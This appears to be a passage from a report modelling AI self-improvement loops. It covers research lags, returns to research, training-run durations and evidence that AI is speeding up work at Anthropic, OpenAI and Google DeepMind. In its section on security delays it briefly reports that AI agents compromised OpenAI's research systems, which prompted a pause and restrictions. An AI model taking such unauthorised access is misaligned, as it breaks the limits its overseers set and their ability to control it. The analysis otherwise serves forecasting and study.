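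Research always takes time, so these rates are upper limits for a given R and set of weights. Trammell's constraints would lower them, probably most in the fastest loops.

### Why the earliest effects matter most

The average lag explains only part of these differences. If the whole effect on the industrial curve arrived at its average lag of 6.7 years, a loop with an R of 10 would grow by 35 percent a year. The loop instead grows by 135 percent a year because the effect is spread out, with the largest part at the beginning.

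An early gain can go through the loop again before a late one has arrived. The factor exp(−s × n) in the equation accounts for this. When a lead grows at a continuously compounded rate of 135 percent a year, the lead one year ago was about a quarter of today's, and the lead five years ago was about a thousandth. The older lead therefore contributes comparatively little now, even if its weight is large.

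On the industrial curve, about 14 percent of the effect arrives within the first year. With an R of 10, that portion alone would return 1.4 units of improvement for every unit put in, enough to keep the loop accelerating even if the rest of the effect never arrived. On the older farm curve, only half a percent arrives in the first ten years, so even a strong loop gets almost no feedback until much later.

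A gestation lag can greatly reduce growth for the same reason. If research on the industrial curve has no effect for its first two years, the average lag rises by less than a third, but growth falls by two thirds when R is 10 and by only about a third when R is 2. A two-year wait matters less in a weak loop because the loop already grows slowly.

A formula in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* makes the pattern easier to see. If the lags follow a gamma distribution, then

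s = b × (R^(1/c) − 1)

where b is the rate at which the tail fades and c describes the shape. When c is one, the effect is largest at the start and fades from there, which is the industrial curve. Growth is then proportional to R − 1, so raising R from 2 to 10 makes it nine times as fast. For the older farm curve, c is 10 and b is about 0.36, and growth depends on the tenth root of R. The same increase in R then makes growth only 3.6 times as fast. The formula gives 2.6 and 9 percent for this curve, slightly below the table, because it counts the lag from a slightly different starting point and has no cut-off at fifty years.

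Long lags make a loop's growth rate less sensitive to its exact strength, as long as that strength is above one. If feedback starts quickly, the forecast depends heavily on both the strength and the first few months of the lag curve.

### When fading weakens the loop

The industrial curve seems to imply, oddly, that faster depreciation of research can speed up growth. When the curve's weights add up to one, the loop's growth rate is the depreciation rate multiplied by R − 1. A loop with an R of 2 would apparently grow twice as fast if research depreciated by 30 percent a year instead of 15.

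This happens because the calculation holds the total effect constant. If a larger share fades each year but the total stays the same, research must have more effect at the start, and an earlier effect speeds up the loop. Real fading normally leaves the early effect unchanged and removes some of the later effect, which shrinks the total and slows the loop.

Suppose that an improvement at first adds to the lead at a rate of 0.30 a year and that this contribution fades at a depreciation rate of 15 percent a year. The total contribution is 0.30/0.15, so R is 2, and the lead grows by 15 percent a year. If the contribution instead fades by 30 percent a year, the total falls to 0.30/0.30, so R is 1 and the lead stops growing. If it fades any faster, the lead shrinks. In this version, the growth rate is 0.30 minus the depreciation rate.

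Delay slows a loop by moving the weights later, but it doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. Fading removes weight, which lowers R and can turn an accelerating loop into one that dies away. If R is 1.2 and a quarter of each improvement's effect is lost before it can help with further research, the effective strength is 0.9 and the loop dies away.

Burtsev includes this kind of loss in R from the start, by counting only the share of a potential gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next AI system. That share can be low even in a highly automated laboratory if many AI-written improvements fail when combined. It can also fall as the volume of research rises, if human reviewers or test hardware can't keep up.

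## How the assumed lag changes estimates of returns to research

The examples so far took the returns to research, r, as given. Forecasters have to estimate r from history by dividing past growth in technology by past growth in research input. To do this, they must decide which years of research produced which years of progress, so assuming the wrong lag can bias their estimate of r and any forecast that uses it.

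### Growth per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known comparison between research and progress in the same period. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers over many decades, it divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

Bloom and colleagues, as Alston and Pardey recount, estimated that American research effort was 23 times as large in the 2000s as in the 1930s. Productivity nevertheless grew more slowly, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 42. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They concluded that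 ideas are getting harder to find.

Ideas can get harder to find even when r is high. If a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed percentage forever, r would be infinite, and the evidence rules that out. Suppose chip density doubled every two years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 45 years. Density then grew roughly five times as fast as research, so r was about 5. For the whole American economy, research rose 23-fold in 70 years, or about 4.5 percent a year. If productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year, r was about one third. Growth per researcher fell in both cases, but a loop would need very different amounts of help from AI to accelerate.

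### The objection from farm research

Alston and Pardey agree that growth per researcher has fallen. Using their own spending figures, they find a 38-fold decline between 1935 and 2005. They deny that this shows researchers becoming less productive, because the measure compares each year's growth with the same year's research. For farming, Bloom and colleagues did use productivity growth over the following five years, but the lag curves usually used for farm research peak much later.

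Growth per researcher can mislead because it can fall even when a dollar of research buys as much usable knowledge as ever. Suppose each dollar always adds the same amount to the knowledge stock, with the same lag weights, and 1 percent more knowledge raises productivity by 0.3 percent. If spending grows by 4 percent a year for decades, productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year. If spending growth then slows to 2 percent, productivity growth eventually falls to 0.6 percent. Growth per researcher declines throughout both periods.

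This defends the researchers, but it doesn't raise r. On a steady path the knowledge stock grows as fast as spending, so r in this kind of model equals the elasticity, here 0.3. At that value, doubling research would eventually raise productivity by only 23 percent. Alston and Pardey's model therefore also has steeply diminishing returns, but in the link between knowledge and productivity, whereas Bloom and colleagues put them in the link between researchers and ideas.

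Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, writing in the original paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some senses be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey say they would have much less quarrel with a paper that claimed only that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Only this narrower claim matters for the AI loop, because r compares growth rates and does not depend on how anyone counts ideas.

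### Eight lag models on the same farm data

If the choice of lag greatly changed r, the effect should show up in farming, where the proposed lags differ by decades. Alston and Pardey reproduce results from a 2022 draft by Wang and colleagues, who fitted eight lag models to the same American data. The table gives each model's elasticity and squared error, which is lower when the model fits better. The peak years for the gamma curves are calculated from their formula.

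| Lag model | Greatest effect | Elasticity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma curve, preferred | about year 12 | 0.307 | 0.074 |
| Gamma curve, slower fading | about year 17 | 0.304 | 0.083 |
| Gamma curve, later peak | about year 24 | 0.247 | 0.096 |
| Older farm gamma curve | about year 24 | 0.235 | 0.098 |
| Trapezoid | years 10 to 15 | 0.299 | 0.073 |
| Industrial curve, fading 10% a year | almost at once | 0.227 | 0.077 |
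| Industrial curve, fading 15% a year | almost at once | 0.205 | 0.078 |
| No lag and no fading | at once, for good | −0.115 | 0.100 |

The assumed research lags in the first seven models differ by more than twenty years, but the estimated elasticities all lie between 0.2 and 0.31. The standard errors are 0.08 to 0.10, so the differences in elasticity could be due to chance. The preferred gamma curve's elasticity also fell slightly between drafts, from 0.307 in 2022 to 0.28 in 2023.

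Alston and Pardey report that when the same economists tried short and long lags on the same data, the benefits per dollar and the rates of return were also surprisingly similar. This is some evidence against the argument that short lags inflate the rate of return.

The squared errors don't favour long lags either. The industrial curves fit almost as well as the best farm curves, and better than the gamma curves that peak in year 24. The case for the preferred curve rests on what economists know about breeding and on two tests for whether two series match only because both are rising. Three of the eight models passed both tests, and all three were gamma curves.

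Only the model with no lag and no fading gave the absurd negative elasticity mentioned earlier. The estimate is a little under twice its standard error, so even its sign is uncertain. The missing lag is probably not the main cause, because the industrial curves have almost no lag and still give a sensible elasticity. More likely causes are that the model assumes nothing fades, or that it alone relates productivity to the amount of knowledge instead of its logarithm.

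For farming, then, r seems to be about 0.2 to 0.3 whichever ordinary lag curve economists use. But each equation also includes a steady trend, which accounts for roughly 1 percent of productivity growth a year in the first seven models. If research caused part of that trend, the true r is higher.

### Counting wheat varieties

Alston and Pardey also tried to measure ideas directly, by counting American wheat varieties that farmers had grown for three years or less. About four new varieties appeared each year around 1920, about eight a year by the mid-1950s, and 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004. The number then surged in the 2010s. Breeders' applications for patent-like protection, available since the early 1970s, followed a similar path.

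Meanwhile, the number of wheat-breeding scientists stayed near 200 from 1970 onward. Inflation-adjusted annual spending rose from under $100 million to about $135 million in the late 2010s. The number of new varieties per scientist therefore rose several-fold. Relative to the knowledge stock, the number of new varieties fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and began rising around 2000.

Accounting for the lag weakens their case. The knowledge stock grew almost fivefold between 1970 and 2017, from $22 million to $106 million, because spending before 1970 was so low. A comparison with same-year spending, the method they reject, makes breeders look more productive than a comparison with the stock does.

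Their conclusion depends much more on what they count as output. Wheat yields rose by a similar amount each year, so their percentage growth slowed even as the number of varieties increased. If many new varieties bring only small gains, breeders can release more of them without speeding up growth. But a measure based on yield growth doesn't count the benefits of maintenance research.

Alston and Pardey add that a review of 3,426 estimates found the rate of return to farm research as high as ever. This supports government funding of research, but it is weak evidence about r. A 1 percent gain is worth more money when the farm sector is larger, so the return per dollar can stay high even if research has to grow faster and faster to sustain the same percentage growth.

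### Why steady growth hides the lag

The farm results are less surprising once the lag is written into the equation for progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the version without a lag. Let a be the logarithm of the level of technology, as before, and let I be research input. With a lag of L years, the speed of progress is

a′(t) = c × I(t−L)^p × exp(−d × a(t))

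Here c is a constant, p is how strongly the speed of progress responds to research input, and d is how fast progress gets harder. If technology grows at a constant rate, rising input must exactly offset rising difficulty, so

p × growth of input = d × growth of technology

Dividing gives r = p/d = growth of technology / growth of input. L cancels for the same reason that a knowledge stock grows as fast as spending when spending growth is steady, whatever the lag weights.

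The lag matters when input growth changes. Suppose r is really 1, p is also 1, and research input has doubled every year for a long time but now starts to triple every year. An economist divides the current growth of technology by the current growth of input. The table gives the resulting estimates, which are original calculations.

| Years since input growth rose | Estimated r with no lag | Estimated r with a one-year lag |
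|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The estimate starts too low even without a research lag, because the extra input takes time to accumulate and speed up progress. A one-year lag delays its recovery by a year. If input growth had fallen instead, the estimate would have started too high.

Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They show that it works better when p is large, because progress then adjusts faster. More elaborate methods can handle changing growth, but they need good data. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of research input significantly improved the fit over assuming that input has no effect. In those cases, economists have little hope of estimating the lag from the data.

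### Estimates for AI software

Input growth in AI research has probably changed a good deal. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways, neither of which includes a research lag.

The first method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) measures research input by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It measures output with published estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given performance has fallen. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90 percent range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

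The forecast depends heavily on which part of those ranges is right. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives an r of about 1.4. They calculate that AI progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else got in the way. Under the same assumptions, progress would slow down if r were below one.

Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate of output for each field, so they assumed that progress had been constant. With so little data, they could not also have estimated a lag. Counting papers already includes a short delay, since researchers do the work before they publish it. Assuming a longer lag would lower r if the number of papers grew fastest when deep learning was new, because progress would then be matched to older research, which grew faster. It would raise r if the growth in papers sped up later.

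Their second method uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms tripled. Ho and Whitfill give computing two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. In logarithms, research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in input gives an r of about 0.96.

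They list several reasons why these figures could be wrong. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which probably grew more slowly than its own. Total research input may therefore have grown less than OpenAI's, in which case r may be higher. Progress may also have sped up when laboratories began training models to reason at length. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Economists may be crediting researchers with gains that depended on having more chips, because chips and algorithms improved together and some algorithms help much more in large training runs.

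In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed, so AI can add only to the labour part of research. With computing accounting for two thirds of research input, Ho and Whitfill cut all their estimates to a third of their original values, which puts all of them below the threshold of one. In this report's terms, this lowers the loop strength R but does not change r. The correction is larger than most plausible lags would make, though it depends on how easily extra researchers can substitute for experiments.

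### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop has already passed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests of AI models, and multiply three numbers:

R = r × (rise in research input per unit of capability) × (units of capability per unit of algorithmic progress)

To calculate r, they use a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency and a rough tripling of staff and experimental computing, which gives ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The last number is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 units. They estimate this number from the relationship between models' scores and the computing used to train them, assuming that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as an equal proportional increase in computing.

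With those values, R reaches one when an extra unit of capability raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Opus 4.7, so R would have reached one at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how close the loop is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 units lower. They assume AI gave engineers no clear help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 units, that gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per unit, which implies an R of about 0.56.

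Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period. They also think the gain per unit has been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose".

They also describe a way to estimate the middle number from the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. By their reading of earlier work, an extra unit of capability is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. Even at 30 percent, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending for R to reach one. They found no public data on this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that part could still be small.

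### The same calibration with year-old inputs

Cunningham and colleagues pair progress and research input without a lag. They state that their formula for r is exact only when technology grows at a constant rate, and AI research input may no longer fit that condition.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's progress reflects research input from a year ago, when input was doubling every year, and that input now triples every year. If algorithms are still tripling in efficiency each year, that growth should be compared with the older growth rate of input, so r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. The threshold falls from 15 percent to about 10 percent per unit of capability. With the same estimate of 9 percent, R rises from 0.56 to 0.89, which is still below one, but only slightly.

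Nobody has shown that input growth followed this pattern. The amount of computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which suggests that some inputs were already growing fast. If the older input was quadrupling, the same correction would lower r to 0.8 and raise the threshold to 19 percent. The table shows these cases alongside two other published estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list.

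| Growth of algorithms per year | Growth of the input that produced it | r | Threshold per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold (their calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold, a year earlier | 1.6 | 10% |
| 3-fold | 4-fold, a year earlier | 0.8 | 19% |
| 2.5-fold (main training stage, largest models) | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

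The highest estimate of the rate of progress would put the threshold below 9 percent without assuming any lag. The lag can change r substantially, but so can the choice of what counts as algorithmic progress, and nobody has measured the lag or algorithmic progress well.

Algorithms that work only at large scale are another reason for a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Much of the past progress that looks like a return to research would then have come from buying chips. In a software loop with fixed chips, the same research would soon stop producing gains.

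The recent jump in AI coding creates the opposite risk. If a forecaster divided algorithmic progress measured in 2024 by the growth of research input in 2026, r would look very small, even though most of the new work came too late to affect that progress. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this error by leaving the jump out of their calculation.

Later data could help distinguish an r of 1 from an r of 1.6. If research input keeps tripling every year, algorithmic efficiency should also keep tripling each year if r is 1, but its growth should speed up over a few years to about 5.7-fold a year if r is 1.6. Current estimates of progress differ by more than the gap between these two rates, so economists would need to apply the same measure for several years.

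A lag that raises the estimate of r also slows the loop. With an R of 0.56, an initial improvement of 10 percent eventually grows to about 23 percent, ignoring compounding. With an R of 0.89, it grows to about 93 percent, but roughly half of that is still to come after five trips round the loop. If each trip takes a year, a forecaster who corrected r for the lag but left the lag out of the model of the loop would expect those gains years too early.

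## How long one round of improvement takes in AI laboratories

The one year per round of improvement in these examples was a guess, because AI laboratories do not publish how long their rounds take. Outsiders have to estimate this from the histories of particular methods and models. Muon, the training procedure that Moonshot adapted for Kimi K2, is a good first example because much of its development was public.

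### From a half-hour experiment to a leading model

A language model learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Muon is a way of calculating those adjustments. In October 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan tried it in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Muon cut the record from about 31 minutes to 25. With runs this short, a contestant can test dozens of ideas in a day.

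Applying Muon to larger models took longer. By December, Jordan had used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as in the contest, in roughly ten hours. In February 2025 Moonshot reported training a model with 16 billion parameters, after finding that Muon needed two changes to work well at that size. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, needed another change because some of its internal values grew so large that training became unstable. Moonshot added a step that limits these values and released the model in July 2025.

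Muon went from its first record to a leading model in nine months, while Marquis took seventeen years from cross to release. The half-hour experiments took up very little of Muon's nine months. Most of that time went on larger models, which had problems the small ones had not shown. Chan and colleagues point out that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, though better ways of extrapolating from them could reduce the number of steps in between.

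Other methods have taken from two months to more than two years to move from a published paper into a leading model. Google researchers described grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, in May 2023, and Meta used it in Llama 2 that July. Multi-token prediction, in which a model is trained to predict several words ahead, appeared in a paper in April 2024 and in DeepSeek's V3 eight months later. Multi-query attention, an older way to save memory, was published in November 2019, and Google used it in PaLM 29 months later.

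These examples are all successes from companies that describe their models in some detail. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret may use an idea long before anyone publishes it. Some research also takes much longer than work on any single method. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research.

### Training, testing and use

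DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to work out how long each stage of training lasted. The main stage used 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts took another two or three days. DeepSeek then made R1 from the same base model by training it on problems whose answers a computer could check. This later training, called post-training, took 198 hours for an experimental version and about 80 for R1, not counting failed attempts and data preparation. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3.

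The largest training runs last longer. Chan and colleagues estimate that they take three months or more, and consider them the most important stage that would take a long time no matter how capable the researchers are. Post-training has probably grown longer too, since laboratories now use far more computing power for it than DeepSeek did.

Testing times vary more than training times. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that safety testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but only days with some newer OpenAI models. Laboratories can use a model internally before they finish those tests, so a long test does not necessarily delay research.

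Security problems can delay a round of improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of post-training on its latest models, after AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) had compromised the company's research systems in July. In August, OpenAI restricted work on one class of model, Astra, and the number of chips assigned to it fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers found other uses for about 85 percent of the computing this freed, so the restriction delayed work on Astra much more than it reduced total research.

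Researchers can start using a new model almost as soon as it is ready, but learning to rely on AI took longer. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. That took sixteen months, while hybrid corn took four years to go from 10 to 90 percent of Iowa's corn land. The models were also improving during part of those sixteen months, so users probably take much less time to adopt a good new model.

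### The same stages in wheat and software

The table sets these durations beside the history of Marquis.

| Stage | Marquis wheat | AI method or model |
|---|---|---|
| First trials | about 12 years of crossing and sorting | minutes to hours per small experiment |
| Larger trials | 5 years of plots, baking tests and field trials | hours to weeks per test |
| Growth | one summer per generation | two to more than three months of training |
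| Improvement after growth | impossible | days for R1, probably longer now |
| Final checks | part of the larger trials | days to six months |
| Making copies | seed still scarce after release | minutes to hours |
| Adoption | 9 years to reach widest use | days to months inside a laboratory |

Copying is barely a stage in AI development, because a trained model is a file. Wheat varieties perform differently in different soils, and Marquis wheat did worse than Red Fife in parts of Alberta. A laboratory doesn't have to adapt its model to local conditions in this way, because researchers in one company do similar work on similar chips. Wheat breeding also has no equivalent of post-training, since a breeder can't improve a plant that has already grown and has to wait for the next generation.

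The closest match is between a training run and a growing season, because both involve a wait that extra staff can't remove. But a laboratory can start training on any day of the year and choose how long to train.

### Why release dates mislead

New leading models appear at much shorter intervals than these durations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists seven models that each set a new record between May 2024 and February 2025, excluding models trained to reason at length. The average gap between consecutive records was 48 days, and the longest was 96.

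Three companies made those seven models, so the gaps between releases partly reflect how many companies were releasing them. Even at a single company, the gaps can be much shorter than the generation time, just as a family may have children two years apart although a human generation takes nearly thirty years. A laboratory with several projects under way could release a model every two months and still need a year to turn one idea into a model that helps find the next idea.

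An AI laboratory also has more than one generation time, because not every improvement has to wait for a new training run. Suppose a loop has a strength of 2, and a fifth of each improvement's effect arrives after 0.1 years, two fifths after 0.4 years and the rest after a year. The formula for mixed delays then gives a small lead a continuously compounded growth rate of 140 percent a year, compared with 69 percent if the whole effect took a year. The shares are invented, but the example suggests that a forecaster who knows only the length of training runs could be wrong about the loop's speed by a factor of two.

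### How a laboratory could shorten the round

The simplest way to save time is to keep improving a model that already exists. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and o3 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, so OpenAI made rapid improvements for eleven months using the same base model. OpenAI has since trained new base models, which suggests that it expected gains it could not get from further post-training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far a model can improve without retraining.

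Better algorithms can also shorten training itself, as in Forethought's analysis of retraining. How much a laboratory would shorten its runs depends on a trade-off. Suppose it wants the best possible model on a certain date, has a fixed number of chips, and can't change its algorithms once training has begun. A run of L months gets L months of computing but uses algorithms that are L months out of date. If the efficiency of algorithms grows at a continuous rate of ρ a month, the amount of useful training is proportional to

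L × exp(−ρ × L)

This is greatest when L equals 1/ρ. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which makes ρ about 0.15 per month and the best length 6.5 months. If the supply of computing also grows fourfold a year, the best length falls to 3.7 months, close to the length of laboratories' actual training runs. Researchers at Epoch AI have used similar reasoning. Two of them, Emberson and Edelman, predicted in 2025 that the longest runs would stop getting longer by around 2027.

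If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, the best length for a training run would fall from 6.5 months to about 20 days. Laboratories would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs as research sped up, even if they weren't trying to reduce the generation time. This favours Forethought's gradual case, in which retraining slows acceleration by only about 20 percent.

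A training run can't be shortened indefinitely, because its adjustments to the model have to happen in order. The published figures for DeepSeek's V3 imply roughly 235,000 adjustments, at about 20 seconds each. To finish the same run in a day, each adjustment would have to take about a third of a second. Adding chips helps up to a point, but the chips have to exchange results for every adjustment, which takes time. A laboratory can also make fewer adjustments and base each one on more text, but beyond a certain amount, extra text improves an adjustment very little. Faster chips and connections would help more if they were built.

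Debugging takes up some of the remaining time. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. When a long run goes wrong, the time spent debugging it may add directly to the generation time.

### Why extra researchers cannot always buy speed

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a day, so full automation could give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

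Trammell doubts that a laboratory could make good use of all its extra researchers at once. A company can double its output by doubling its factories, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time and then combine the results.

The usual growth models assume that twice as many researchers are less than twice as productive, but they also imply that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell adds a ceiling. In his model, progress depends on the research effort available or the amount a laboratory can use at once, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise the ceiling, and his example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

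Researchers need the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones, because no number of chips would let a laboratory run every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter in a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe.

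AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large jump in the ceiling when AI takes over. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually give AI researchers more varied ways of thinking than a human team has. They could also make each one better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without adding more researchers.

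Trammell's three cases, described earlier, depend on how fast this ceiling rises. Suppose the returns to research, r, are 1, and a 1 percent improvement in AI adds 1.5 percent to the available research effort. The table gives an example of each case, with loop strengths calculated from these invented figures.

| Rise in the ceiling when AI gets 1 percent better | Loop strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
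| 1.5 percent or more | 1.5 | the usual acceleration |
| 1.2 percent | 1.2 | acceleration, but slower |
| 1 percent | 1.0 | faster growth that does not keep accelerating |

These cases affect how forecasters should use estimates of r. If past data showed that algorithms had improved more slowly than research input grew, an explosion on fixed inputs would also be impossible in Trammell's model. Faster improvement would not make an explosion certain, because past laboratories never had enough researchers to test the ceiling.

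One proposed experiment would measure how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much that number can rise. Keeping the period fixed separates the effect of duplicated work from the tendency of any problem to get harder as people solve the easier parts.

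The experiment would mainly help to estimate loop strength, since duplicated work reduces how much AI adds to useful research. It would be less useful for estimating generation time, because NanoGPT runs take minutes and the agents would rarely have to wait for a result, whereas they would have to wait for a three-month training run.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

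METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

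The comparison period may also make the change look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had already sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024. If so, METR's baseline averages a slower period with a faster one, and Anthropic's pace just before October 2025 was already above that average.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

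The pace of progress can double while the loop is still below the threshold. Below it, a loop eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − R). If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which requires an R of only 0.4. If half of the earlier progress came from growth in computing, AI must have sped up the other half by more, and R is about 0.53.

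These calculations are this report's own. They assume that AI gave little help before October 2025 and that its recent help has already had its full effect. If the newest models have not yet sped up the research that will produce their successors, R is higher than calculated. A loop above the threshold could also double its pace and then become much faster.

Another estimate starts from the work of individual researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because AI research also needs computing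 power.

Both estimates concern how much AI adds to research, so they are relevant to the loop's strength, but neither gives a generation time. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by making improvements of the same size twice as often, or improvements twice as large at the same intervals. To distinguish these cases, METR would have to publish when researchers first used each internal model and how much better it was than the previous one.

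### Shares of tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. The share varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

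These shares also mostly concern loop strength, though some of the tasks affect delay too. If a training run fails at 3 a.m., an agent watching it may reduce the lost time from hours to minutes, though it does not make the run itself faster. Researchers can't use a new model until somebody has written the code to run it, so failures at that step could lengthen the generation time.

In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had required at least one human intervention. An agent that stops on Friday evening to ask a question may wait until Monday for the answer. OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then, and running more experiments does not necessarily make each one faster.

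### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR's. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

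The October finding is better evidence about the pace, since it comes from a measurement. But Kavukcuoglu could still be right about the cause. If research is getting harder, AI's help may have kept the index rising steadily, which would be consistent with a moderate loop strength. The index could also have missed a recent change, because with a generation time of six months or more, much of the help AI gave researchers in the summer of 2026 would not yet have affected an index published in October.

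## How delays in chips, power and adoption slow the wider loop

A better training method can get from a small experiment into a leading AI model within months. AI can also speed up its own progress outside the laboratory, through chip factories, power grids and the customers who pay for both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these routes together.

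### How research in one field feeds another

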